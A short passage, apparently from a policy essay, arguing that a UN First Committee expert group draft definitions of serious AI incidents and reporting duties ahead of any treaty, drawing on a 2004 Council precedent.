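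The preparation would still be useful if an accident changed minds. The Council could act quickly in 2004 partly because the treaties had already defined the weapons. For AI, governments would first have to define what counts as a serious incident, how soon a developer must report it and which models the reporting duty covers. The First Committee could ask an expert group to draft those definitions without waiting for a treaty. The group could begin with whatever threshold the United States and China choose for their own channel.
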